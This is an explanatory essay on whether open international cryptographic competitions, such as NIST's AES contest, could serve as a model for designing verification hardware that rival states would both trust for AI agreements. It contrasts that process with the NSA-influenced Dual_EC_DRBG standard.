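# Open international cryptographic competitions as a model for jointly trusted AI verification hardware

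## Background: verification hardware, open design and competitions

An open cryptographic competition is a public process for choosing an encryption standard. A sponsor publishes a call, anyone in the world may submit a design, and researchers, including rival entrants, then try to break the submissions over several rounds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this process to choose AES, the cipher that now protects most wireless networks and web traffic.

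Verification hardware is a much newer idea, and most of it does not exist yet. The term covers devices on or near AI chips that produce evidence about what those chips have been doing, so that one state can check whether another is keeping an agreement on AI. Two rival states would have to trust the same device, although each has good reason to suspect anything the other makes. Cryptographers have faced a similar problem, and banks, armies and governments now rely on ciphers designed by strangers in other countries. The question is whether rival states could use a similar multinational process to produce verification devices that both would accept.

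### What there would be to check

The rules to be verified are still hypothetical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives examples: testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, halting work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, disclosing how much computation went into each model, and restricting models built for military use. Checking any of these rules mostly means finding out which models, data and code a state's large computing clusters actually ran. "Large" here means thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Checking anything much smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

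The easiest rule to picture is a cap on the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, which equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip completes per second, times the run's length in seconds. As an illustration, 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the cap were 2 × 10^25, a state could appear to comply by declaring that the run lasted only 45 days. It could also declare one run truthfully and hide a second one on the same chips, or do the forbidden work in a secret data centre.

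Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will pick whichever of these routes is least likely to be detected, so the arrangement is roughly as good as its weakest check. Verification hardware mainly helps with clusters that other states already know about. A network tap could log a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a power meter could show 90 days of full load when the declared figure is 45, but neither device provides information about a building where nobody has installed it.

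### The two-sided trust problem

Using terms borrowed from computer security, the field calls the state whose AI activity is being examined the Prover, and the state or body examining it the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state has both roles.

The Prover worries about espionage and sabotage. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets, and a network tap sits where such data passes. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could carry hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and they suggest keeping the devices off the internet partly so that the Verifier cannot easily send a message to many of them at once.

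The Verifier has the opposite worry, that somebody has rigged the device. If the Prover designed or manufactured it, it might report compliance whatever the chips were doing. Even a sound device would sit in the Prover's building, on the Prover's power supply, possibly for years, and might not withstand a determined attempt to open and alter it. Experience with commercial hardware offers little reassurance. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

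If the Prover supplies the device, the Verifier gains little beyond the Prover's word, which it already had. If the Verifier supplies it, the Prover has to connect a rival's electronics to its most sensitive computers. Reciprocity doesn't solve either problem. If two states each supply their own devices, neither can believe the other's reports, and if they supply each other's, both have to connect a rival's electronics. A neutral supplier would solve the problem if one existed, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust.

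Baker and colleagues describe a partial exception, a "trusted cluster", which is a small set of computers that the Verifier provides and operates while the Prover controls the room and limits what information leaves it. This lets each side guard against the risk that concerns it. The arrangement seems workable for a separate room of computers that analyse data. It is harder to apply to a device wired in among thousands of working chips, because the device might disrupt them without sending anything out.

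For such devices, Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same design, which should be open source and as simple as possible. Each side would vet the design, and they might develop it jointly. Petrie and colleagues also want a fully open design for flexHEG, their proposed module for AI chips. But sharing a design requires a way to choose it and to convince both sides that it was vetted thoroughly. Baker and colleagues briefly mention a NIST contest as one way to get outsiders to attack finished proposals.

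### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have had an answer since 1883 to the concern that publishing a security device's design is reckless. That year, Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a cipher system that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

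Kerckhoffs objected on practical grounds to secrecy, by which he meant keeping secret the tables, codebooks and machines that officers needed to use the system, as distinct from the key. He wrote that even without corrupt clerks, if too many people held the secret, it could be exposed in any battle in which one of them took part. An army that relied on secret codebooks therefore had to restrict them to its most senior commanders, which defeated much of the purpose. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that France's neighbours could copy and adopt if it suited them.

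Later teaching materials add to the case for open design. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* notes that systems reach an enemy through mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering. *Data Protection and Security*, a set of course notes from METU, observes that algorithms are hard to change once in use and that a designer can very easily make a small mistake that ruins one, so open evaluation is the better process. Kerckhoffs required only that a design remain secure if exposed, which an army could achieve while still keeping the design secret. The concern about mistakes goes further because it gives designers a reason to publish deliberately.

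Both arguments apply to verification hardware, especially the first. Kerckhoffs was concerned with equipment that the enemy might capture, but a verification device stays throughout its working life with the party that has the strongest motive to defeat it.

### Keys, ciphers, hashes and signatures

A key is a secret number that controls a cryptographic algorithm. Two people who use the same published algorithm cannot read each other's messages if their keys differ. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many for anyone to try them all.

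A block cipher uses a key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks. AES turns 128 bits of readable text into 128 bits of ciphertext, and anyone with the same key can reverse the process. An attack is any method that recovers the text or the key with less work than the designers claimed, and cryptanalysis is the search for such methods.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as the file's fingerprint, and it needs no key. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely. It should be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint.

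A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer computes a hash of the data and processes it with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A verification device might sign its logs this way. Its private key would have to stay secret however open the design was, because a Prover who extracted the key could forge any report. Petrie and colleagues therefore want an enclosure that erases the key when tampered with.

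A weak hash function undermines the signatures that rely on it. *Cryptographic Competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) gives the example of MD5, a hash function published in 1992. Cryptanalysts raised alarms early, but nobody publicly produced collisions until 2004. Researchers later used collisions to forge the certificates by which web browsers recognise websites. The makers of the Flame malware were also exploiting MD5 collisions by 2010 or earlier, using an unpublished variant of the technique.

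### How an open competition runs

NIST's *Public Calls Toward Standards & Guidelines for Crypto Primitives* (2022) describes the method in a line, as a timed call for contributions "followed by intense public analysis". The agency's fuller account is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, in which NIST (2016) set out the usual sequence:

1. NIST discusses the need for a new algorithm in public and invites comments on its draft criteria. It then issues a formal call with the submission requirements, the schedule and the criteria for selection.
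2. Researchers anywhere in the world send in designs. The winners agree to give up their intellectual property claims, so that everyone can use the result without royalties.
3. Anyone may attack the candidates and publish the findings. NIST holds a conference in each round, usually alongside a major research conference, to go through the results.
4. After each round NIST names the candidates that go forward and publishes its reasons. The last round usually has about five.
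5. NIST picks the winner on the strength of its own analysis and the public's, and writes a final report.
6. NIST publishes a draft standard and takes comments, for at least 90 days if it is a new federal standard. The Secretary of Commerce approves the final text, and NIST reviews it at least every five years.

Narrowing the list of candidates matters because few people in the world can do serious cryptanalysis, and a shorter list lets them spend more time on each design. NIST considers competitions most useful when a proposal needs a great deal of new cryptanalysis, but warns that they are slow and expensive. CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that also detect tampering with a message, took about six years from its announcement in 2013.

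The procedure is open at almost every step except the final choice. NIST, an agency of one government, acknowledges in its account that it makes that choice itself. However, a sponsor does not have to be an agency. Bernstein, who organised CAESAR, left its decisions to a committee of 17 cryptographers, who at the start worked in ten countries, not including China.

### Three things "trust" can mean

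A government that trusts a piece of cryptographic equipment might believe that the design contains no trapdoor, a deliberately planted weakness that only the holder of a secret can use. It might also believe that the design contains no undiscovered accidental flaws, or that the device matches the published design. Evidence for one of these beliefs doesn't necessarily support the others.

Cipher competitions address trapdoors and accidental flaws. Besides public attack, the main tool against trapdoors is requiring designers to justify their choices. NIST asks for a rationale for each new algorithm, including the origin of any constants, which are fixed numbers that a dishonest designer could choose for a hidden purpose. CAESAR also required entrants to analyse how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher and to declare that they had hidden none. Bernstein concedes that an attacker can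 lie. Barring known intelligence agencies would not help much either, because they can enter through paid consultants. But requiring an explanation gives other people something to check for flaws, and some of them are competitors who want their own designs to win.

A competition helps catch accidental flaws by giving designs attention and time, but sometimes too little of both. The European eSTREAM contest selected eight ciphers for its final portfolio in 2008 and removed one, F-FCSR, five months later because cryptanalysts had broken it. Bernstein illustrates the remaining risk with a rough example that uses invented figures. Of 1,000 past designs, cryptanalysts broke 100 within three years and another 10 over the following twelve. A contest that picks at random from the 900 survivors after three years has at least a 10 in 900 chance, a little over 1%, of choosing a design that someone can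 break. Real contests choose more carefully. Still, 1% is enormous to cryptographers, who worry about odds of one in 2^64, and it leaves out any break that the public never finds.

Cipher competitions do not address whether a built device matches its design. They do not need to, because a cipher is a mathematical function. A state that distrusts every foreign supplier can write its own software or make its own chips from the published specification, then check that the outputs match those of other implementations. China, for example, could use AES without buying anything from an American company.

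If the Verifier builds its own copy of the verification hardware at home, it learns nothing about the copy in the Prover's data centre, which is the one both sides need to have confidence in. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. But they also list a basic step in this work, checking a scanned chip layout against the code that describes its design, among the unsolved research problems.

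## The AES competition, 1997–2001

AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. IBM designed DES with involvement from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. A DES key is only 56 bits long, which allows about 7 × 10^16 possible keys. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted the key short enough for its own computers to find by trying every possible key.

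Two of those critics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, asked for a longer key before DES became a standard. Bernstein recounts that at a government workshop in 1976, representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola objected that DES was already close to the largest design that would fit on a chip, and that a longer key might delay manufacturing by one or two years. Bernstein doubts this, because IBM reportedly had a commercially viable chip before March 1975. Even if the claim was true, such a delay looks trivial for a standard that NIST did not withdraw until 2005.

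Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, tells the story from inside NIST, where he led the work on AES. Complaints about the DES key never went away, and in the 1990s faster computers proved the critics right. In 1997 thousands of computers, working together over 96 days, found a DES key by trying one value after another. A year later a purpose-built machine, Deep Crack, did it in 56 hours. (At Deep Crack's speed, the same search for a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^19 years.)

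Meanwhile the government had further damaged its credibility. In 1993 it announced the Clipper Chip, a tamper-resistant device containing SKIPJACK, a classified cipher with an 80-bit key. Officials with a court order would be able to decrypt any message the chip encrypted. Academics objected that they could not examine the cipher, so the government asked five experts to review it for them. The experts reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but according to Smid they changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the system for recovering keys. Smid wonders whether a larger community would have caught it earlier.

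The US government had a few chosen experts vouch for the secret design of its Clipper chip, but this failed to persuade even its own citizens. The same approach might tempt states that want to keep their verification hardware private, and it is much cheaper than holding a contest.

### The call

In January 1997, NIST announced that it would look for a new cipher in public rather than settle for Triple DES, which runs DES three times and is correspondingly slow. In April it held a workshop on the requirements, where participants said that keys of 128 and 256 bits should be mandatory. Smid considers this very significant because people outside the government had now openly chosen the key length, a choice the government had repeatedly had to defend.

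NIST issued the formal call on 12 September 1997. The cipher had to be a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, free of royalties worldwide. Entrants had to submit a full specification, working source code and an analysis of known attacks. NIST would judge the designs first on security and then on cost, which covered licensing, speed and memory use. It would also consider qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

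NIST had no money to pay outside researchers. Instead, it offered the winners the honour of seeing their cipher become a US standard, and gave everyone else interesting ciphers to attack and write papers about. Few academic cryptographers had travelled to the April workshop on NIST's campus, so the agency held its later meetings alongside research conferences they already attended. The first of these meetings drew 200 people, compared with 73 at the workshop.

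US export law, which restricted the sale of encryption products abroad, was an obstacle. NIST could freely send descriptions of the candidates to other countries, but at first it could send the accompanying software only to people who promised to keep it for personal use. The problem disappeared when programmers outside the United States wrote their own versions of the software from the descriptions.

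The NSA's role was more awkward, because if the agency entered a cipher and won, outsiders might conclude that NIST had rigged the contest. It did not enter. NIST also worried that the NSA might find a weakness in a candidate and classify the finding, which would force NIST to reject the design without giving a reason. The two agencies discussed this problem but found no good solution, and NIST went ahead hoping it would not come up. Smid says it never did. But no contest rule could have prevented an intelligence agency from finding a weakness and telling nobody.

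### Fifteen candidates

NIST received 21 submissions and accepted the 15 that were complete. The accepted ciphers came from designers in twelve countries, which did not include China or Russia. Five ciphers came from the United States, two from Canada, and one each from Australia, Belgium, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Designers from Britain, Israel and Norway jointly submitted Serpent.

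The attacks began at the first conference, in California in August 1998, where designers presented their ciphers and audience members suggested weaknesses on the spot. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five candidates: LOKI97, FROG, MAGENTA, DEAL and SAFER+. MAGENTA came from Deutsche Telekom, so the backing of a large national company evidently gave a candidate little protection from attack.

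Attendees in Rome filled in a sheet to indicate which ciphers they thought should go forward. LOKI97 got one vote in favour and 86 against, and MAGENTA one in favour and 84 against. The votes did not exactly match how well the ciphers had withstood attack. HPC, an American entry, got 78 votes against, although Smid lists it among the ciphers that had held up fairly well, while SAFER+ got only 24 against despite the claimed attack. NIST treated the sheets as unofficial feedback, but the five finalists it named in August 1999 were the same five ciphers that had come top in Rome.

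### The finalists and their security margins

All five finalists repeat a short series of scrambling steps, and each repetition is called a round. More rounds generally make a cipher harder to break but slower to run. Since nobody could break a complete finalist, cryptanalysts attacked versions with some rounds removed. A cipher's security margin is the difference between its full number of rounds and the number they could attack.

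*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), NIST's selection report, gives the fullest account of how the agency judged these margins. It reviews the published attacks on each finalist. The table lists the report's figures beside the votes from Rome.

| Cipher | Submitted by | Rounds in full cipher | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin | Rome votes, for and against |
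|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 32, of which 16 form the core | 11 of the core rounds, with the outer layers removed | High | 58, 6 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | 15 | Adequate | 79, 6 |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Belgium | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key length | 7, 7 or 9 | Adequate | 77, 1 |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | 9 | High | 52, 7 |
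| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and five others | 16 | 6 | High | 64, 3 |

Rijndael and Serpent are the clearest to compare because, unlike the other three, they alter the whole block in every round. With a 128-bit key, Rijndael has about 1.4 times as many rounds as the best attack reached, and Serpent has about 3.6 times as many.

Rijndael was less fragile than these ratios make it look. The seven-round attack on the 128-bit version needs nearly the whole codebook, which is the list of what every possible block encrypts to under the key. The complete list would fill 2^132 bytes. The nine-round attack on the 256-bit version needs data encrypted under the secret key and under 255 other keys related to it in ways the attacker chooses.

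Nechvatal and colleagues also point out that counting attacked rounds penalises ciphers that attract more study. Rijndael was based on an older cipher, Square, and had a known attack that others could extend. A newer design might look safer only because nobody had yet worked out how to attack it. They admit that judging the strength of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". That seems right, and it meant the final decision would depend heavily on how much weight NIST gave to speed.

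### How fast is a cipher?

Published speed figures for the same cipher differed by up to a factor of four. Speed was measured in cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, and fewer cycles per block means a faster cipher. Bernstein collects several measurements for Intel's Pentium, a common desktop processor of the time. Biham, one of Serpent's designers, reported that Rijndael took 1,276 cycles to encrypt a block and Serpent 1,800. The Twofish team reported 320 for Rijndael and estimated 1,100 for Serpent. Another researcher, Osvik, then published Serpent code that took 800.

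A processor running at 133 million cycles per second encrypts about 1.7 million bytes a second at 1,276 cycles per block, and about 6.7 million at 320 cycles. The gap most likely arose because some people wrote better software than others. NIST's own tests had the same problem. They showed CRYPTON, the South Korean entry, as the fastest candidate on a related processor, at 669 cycles against 809 for Rijndael. The Twofish team's figures for that processor put Rijndael ahead, at 291 cycles against 345 for CRYPTON.

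The faster code also reversed a comparison that had favored Serpent. Biham had calculated how fast each cipher would be with only the rounds he thought it needed, 17 for Serpent and 8 for Rijndael. On his figures Serpent was then slightly faster, at 956 cycles to Rijndael's 1,021. The same calculation with the faster code gives roughly 425 cycles for Serpent and 256 for Rijndael, so Rijndael was faster even with the reduced rounds, at least on this processor. However, both ciphers now ran much faster, and as Bernstein notes, this made it more likely that either would be fast enough for its users.

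NIST left the heavily optimised Serpent code out of its speed tables. Nechvatal and colleagues explain that one such version had required 1,000 hours of automated searching, that the results might not carry over to other processors, and that nobody could tell whether other finalists had received the same effort. Bernstein replies that a few dozen computers could do that search in a day, and that people who care about speed will use the fastest code available. The concern about unequal effort is fair, but leaving out the figures made the comparison less like the one users of the finished standard would face.

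The ranking also depended on the hardware. On one kind of reprogrammable chip processing many blocks at once, Serpent encrypted more than twice as fast as the other three finalists tested and took up the least space. Another study found Rijndael better than every other finalist in all respects on a smart card. Rijndael was also at least twice as fast as its rivals on a simple 8-bit processor.

NIST had simulations of custom-made chips, but they used a library of circuit components available only inside the NSA, so outsiders could not repeat the work exactly. They could compare it with a second study that used Mitsubishi Electric's publicly available library. Both found Rijndael the fastest in designs meant for encrypting one block after another. A government that doubted the NSA's figures therefore had other evidence to consult.

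One security argument for preferring the faster cipher is that people switch off encryption that slows their devices. Android required phones to encrypt their storage from 2015 but exempted those on which AES ran too slowly. Google closed that gap only in 2019, with a different cipher that decrypted more than five times as fast as AES on a typical cheap processor. A slower standard might have left more phones unprotected.

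### The choice of Rijndael

The third conference met in New York in April 2000. Researchers had sent NIST 37 papers for the meeting, and the agency collected 136 sets of public comments during the final round. Anyone could read the papers and comments. Most attendees favored choosing a single winner in a show of hands, partly because manufacturers said that if NIST chose several algorithms, they would have to build them all.

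A panel then asked the finalists' designers which cipher they would favour apart from their own. Rijmen chose RC6. The other four all chose Rijndael, on the condition that it have at least 18 rounds, which would have made it slower but given it a larger security margin. Rijmen saw no need for more rounds, and NIST left the number at 10, 12 or 14.

NIST announced on 2 October 2000 that it had chosen Rijndael. It published a draft standard in February 2001, took comments for 90 days, and on 6 December announced final approval of Federal Information Processing Standard 197 (FIPS 197).

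NIST kept broad discretion throughout the competition. Some commenters proposed scoring each cipher numerically with published weights, but the selection team, made up entirely of NIST staff, refused because people could not agree on the weights and many of the criteria were subjective. The team also decided against naming a backup cipher and against adding rounds to any finalist. Adding rounds would have made many existing tests out of date, and people did not agree on how many to add.

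In slides presented afterwards, NIST credited Rijndael's "combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementability, and flexibility", and said that all five finalists appeared secure enough. Bernstein finds this hard to reconcile with NIST's claim that security mattered most, since NIST itself gave Serpent the larger security margin and faulted it only on performance. The two positions are consistent if NIST treated security as a minimum requirement, beyond which extra margin counted for little against speed on a smart card. That policy is defensible, but the 1997 call did not announce it, and a sponsor with a favourite could have used the same freedom to reach a different result.

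The AES competition ended with a cipher that its main competitors respected, so few people had reason to complain. Two rival governments would probably not give a single sponsor so much discretion. They would want to know how much security was enough, and which measurements would count, before the first entry arrived.

### What the reviewers got wrong

Attackers can sometimes break a cipher by observing the machine that runs it, without solving the cipher's mathematics. In a timing attack, the attacker measures how long encryption takes and works out the key from the variations. NIST's reviewers knew about such attacks and ranked the basic operations in each finalist by how hard they were to protect. They classed table lookups, in which a program fetches a stored value from a list, as "not vulnerable to timing attacks", which Bernstein says was incorrect.

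Ordinary processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and very fast store, and take longer to fetch anything else. Fast Rijndael software reads from tables at positions that depend on the secret key. If a table entry is already in the cache, the program finishes slightly sooner. An attacker who times enough encryptions can infer which entries the program used and recover the key from them.

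The mistake affected how NIST compared the finalists. It rated Rijndael and Serpent the easiest to defend, and it marked down MARS and RC6 because they use multiplication and data-dependent rotations. Serpent can also be implemented with simple logical operations instead of tables, which avoids the problem, but NIST's classification did not reflect this advantage over Rijndael.

Nechvatal and colleagues warned that resistance to timing attacks depends on the software and device. Much of their evidence came from smart cards, where caches were less of a concern than on desktop computers. Newer processors from Intel and others have built-in AES instructions, so programs on them no longer need lookup tables. According to Bernstein, however, the original error still causes security problems on other equipment.

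The AES competition attracted hundreds of specialists and lasted nearly four years from announcement to winner. Participants found no fatal flaw in Rijndael's mathematics, but they accepted a false statement about how computers would run it. A competition for verification hardware would therefore have to give attackers real equipment.

### Why other countries accepted it

During the final round NIST heard a rumour that people in Europe expected MARS to win, because it was American and IBM had worked with the agency on DES. Smid writes that a foreign winner would support NIST's claim to have been fair. The choice made that claim more credible partly because it went against American interests, passing over three American finalists.

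The choice also made a planted trapdoor less plausible. A sponsor who wants a trapdoor in a standard needs either a designer who will plant one or a design with a weakness that only the sponsor knows about. Rijndael's designers, two Belgian cryptographers working in public, were unlikely to plant one. They had also published the formula behind the cipher's substitution table, where a trapdoor would be easiest to hide, and offered to let anyone who distrusted the table replace it. None of this rules out the possibility that the NSA had secretly found a weakness in the design.

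In 2003 the NSA gave outsiders some further reassurance by approving AES for classified US information, requiring one of the two longer key lengths for Top Secret material. If the agency had known of a weakness, it would have been risking American secrets, since another country might have found the same one. Public scrutiny has also continued. Mouha and Dworkin (2021) re-examined the standard for NIST in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, and researchers still attack shortened versions of AES, lately with the help of AI systems.

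International bodies adopted AES quickly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had approved DES in 1986, although the United States voted against its own cipher, and later decided that encryption algorithms were not a suitable subject for its standards. After AES, ISO reversed that decision, and it now lists AES among its approved block ciphers. AES is the preferred cipher for secure networks in the Wi-Fi standard, and version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, requires every implementation to support it. By the time of Smid's account, NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,770 AES implementations, compared with fewer than 700 for DES over 30 years.

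Most of these adopters are companies and technical committees, which have less to fear from the NSA than a rival government does. Belgium is also an American ally, so the contest never showed whether the United States would accept a cipher from an adversary. China wrote its own SM algorithms, including the block cipher SM4.

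## Dual_EC_DRBG, Simon and Speck: NSA designs without a competition

NIST has chosen only a few of its standards by competition. The NSA designed several of the others, including the hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-2, which came with no explanation of their design criteria. During the AES competition, anyone could read the candidate designs, see who had proposed each one, object to it and read NIST's reasons for its choice. Publishing a design, by itself, only lets outsiders read it. In two later cases the NSA published a design and asked standards bodies to accept it. NIST accepted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that probably contained a trapdoor, and an ISO committee rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers that nobody had broken.

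### A generator with two unexplained points

Cryptographic keys have to be unpredictable. Computers usually make them with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short secret starting value into a long stream of random-looking bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In a widely used family of signature schemes, predictable random numbers also expose the signer's private key. A verification device with a bad generator could therefore let somebody forge its logs even if its signature algorithm is sound.

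Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) was one of four random number generators in SP 800-90, NIST's 2006 guideline. It works with points on an elliptic curve, each of which has an x and a y coordinate. Adding two points by a set rule gives a third point, and adding s copies of a point P gives a point written sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

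The guideline lists two public points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, called its state. In slightly simplified form, each step consists of two calculations, in which x(...) means a point's x coordinate:

- output = x(sQ), with the first 16 bits dropped
- next state: s′ = x(sP)

On these curves some number d always exists for which P = dQ. As long as nobody knows d, the output gives no practical help in finding the next state. Now suppose that an attacker does know d and sees one output. Leaving aside the 16 missing bits for a moment, the attacker can recover the point R = sQ and multiply it by d:

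dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x coordinate of sP is the next state, from which the attacker can calculate every later output.

The same thing happens with ordinary whole numbers if we wrap around to 0 at 101. Let Q = 7 and d = 5, so P = 35. If the state is 9, the output is 9 × 7 = 63, and the next state is 9 × 35 = 315, which becomes 12 after subtracting 101 three times. An attacker who sees 63 and knows d can multiply 63 by 5, which also gives 315, and learn that the next state is 12. Anyone could find d by division in this small version, but on a suitable elliptic curve only someone who used d to choose the points can know it.

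Dropping 16 bits adds little work for the attacker. The missing bits have 65,536 possible values, and only about half of them give the x coordinate of a point on the curve. (Each x coordinate belongs to two points, but both lead to the same next state.) That leaves roughly 32,768 candidates to check against the generator's next output. On a 256-bit curve, each output is 30 bytes long, and checking two bytes of the next output leaves, on average, less than one wrong candidate. The attacker therefore needs about 32 bytes in total, which matches the requirement in Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, part of a website where cryptographers documented the generator. An eavesdropper could often get 32 bytes easily, since many programs send some random numbers unencrypted before using the same generator to make secret keys.

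### How NIST came to approve it

Much of the public record of NIST's decisions comes from a 2014 review by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), a body of outside advisers. The committee called in seven experts, who each wrote a report. One of them, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, recorded that the NSA had supplied the constants in Dual EC and told NIST it had generated them in a secure, classified way.

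The NSA first took the design to X9, an American committee that writes standards for the financial industry. The design was unlikely to get much public criticism there, because outsiders had little access to X9's discussions and had to pay for its finished standards. The committee added Dual EC to its draft in 2003. Ashur and Luykx point out in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO approved the generator in November 2005, before NIST did. The three bodies' approvals may not have been independent. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) argue in *Dual EC* that the NSA controlled NIST and the American standards institute ANSI, which had accredited X9, and that ANSI controlled ISO.

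According to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer among the seven reviewers, NIST's staff asked a firm called Cygnacom about the points P and Q in October 2004 and learned that the NSA had told the firm not to discuss the matter. By 2005 X9's members knew that whoever chose P and Q could predict the output. A patent application from January of that year described how to generate the points in a way that avoided this problem.

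A second warning came in early 2006, when researchers showed that the output was slightly uneven. With 16 bits missing, about 32,768 curve points could produce any given output, but the exact number varies, so some outputs are a little more likely than others. Dropping more bits would have evened this out. It would also have closed the trapdoor, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of candidates an attacker has to try, and with 128 bits missing the search would be hopeless. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and another of the reviewers, reports that the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this.

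As a compromise, the guideline allowed users to generate their own points by a verifiable method. But it advised them to use the NSA's points, and NIST's testing programme required validated products to include those points. NIST told the reviewers it knew of no one who had asked to validate any others. More than 50 validated products included Dual EC, and some versions of BSAFE, a software library from the security company RSA, used it by default.

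NIST then changed the algorithm in March 2007. The 2006 version let users mix extra data into the state, which interfered with the attack. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* proposes that NIST had added this feature without knowing about the back door, and that the NSA noticed the interference and persuaded NIST to amend the guideline. If this unconfirmed theory is right, the NSA repaired its back door through an ordinary revision to a public document.

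### Six years from warning to withdrawal

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the attack at an informal session of Crypto, a leading cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they noted that the guideline did not state where Q came from and showed what someone who knew the secret number could do. They could not tell whether anyone knew it.

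Bruce Schneier, one of the designers of Twofish, brought the problem to a wider audience that November in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Schneier, 2007). He found the choice hard to explain on engineering grounds. The generator was too slow for anyone to want, and compatibility was no reason to keep it, because a user can swap one generator for another without affecting anyone else. He advised readers not to use it under any circumstances. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and therefore had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

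No outsider could have supplied that evidence. Although anyone could prove that d exists, only someone who had d could demonstrate knowing it, and an intelligence agency with a working trapdoor has every reason to keep it secret. NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The published design alone is enough to answer the second question clearly.

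Leaked evidence changed NIST's mind. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and reopened the guideline for comment, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the new draft. The removal came more than six years after the presentation at Crypto and about nine years after members of X9 had learned of the problem.

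As Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest, publishing the design let people with no connection to the NSA find the weakness, but they could not make NIST act on it. Two states sharing a verification device would be worse off with the same arrangement, because a government that distrusts the sponsor will not wait six years for a leak to force a fix.

The reviewers disagreed about how likely a trapdoor was. Felten thought it highly likely, and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest thought it almost certain. Lipner saw no clear sign of sabotage by either agency in what NIST had told them. The reviewers had little time and saw few original documents, and the NSA was still deciding which of its communications with NIST they could read. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent but said he could not tell whether it had been complicit.

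Rivest and Felten also disagreed about who could have used a trapdoor. Rivest argued that it would work only for the NSA, as long as the NSA kept its number secret. Felten thought it exposed users to others as well, partly because a software vendor could install its own points and gain the same power. Rivest's version is more worrying for two rival states, because the trapdoor gives one side an advantage that the other cannot obtain by studying the design, whereas either side could find an accidental flaw.

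### What the reviewers recommended

NIST had no elliptic-curve experts on staff when it adopted Dual EC, and its cryptographers spent most of their time on the generators they knew best. Felten adds that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that has one determined supporter and seems harmless. John Kelsey, who worked on the guideline at NIST, told cryptographers in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014) that there had been many reasons to reject or modify the design.

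The VCAT advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, document its decisions properly and make sure it was able to reject the NSA's advice. It also encouraged open competitions "where appropriate". Several of the seven experts recommended the AES competition as a model. Preneel thought competitions were expensive but the best guarantee of broad evaluation, and he suggested a lighter version for standards that did not justify a full competition.

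NIST (2014) reported that it had begun an internal review of its cryptographic publications and was reworking its development procedures. It had already told the experts that it would require every standard to acknowledge the NSA's contributions, which NIST had often left vague. Suspicion of the NSA nevertheless persisted into NIST's later competition for post-quantum algorithms.

A competition would probably have eliminated Dual EC. The guideline included four generators, so Dual EC never had to beat the other three, and it was slow, biased and dependent on constants that nobody would explain. Rival entrants would have had good reason to point out these flaws. Bernstein writes that he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without competitions than among those chosen with them. He does not give rates, and standards bodies have held few competitions, so this comparison is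 weaker evidence for competitions than the incentive they give rivals to expose flaws.

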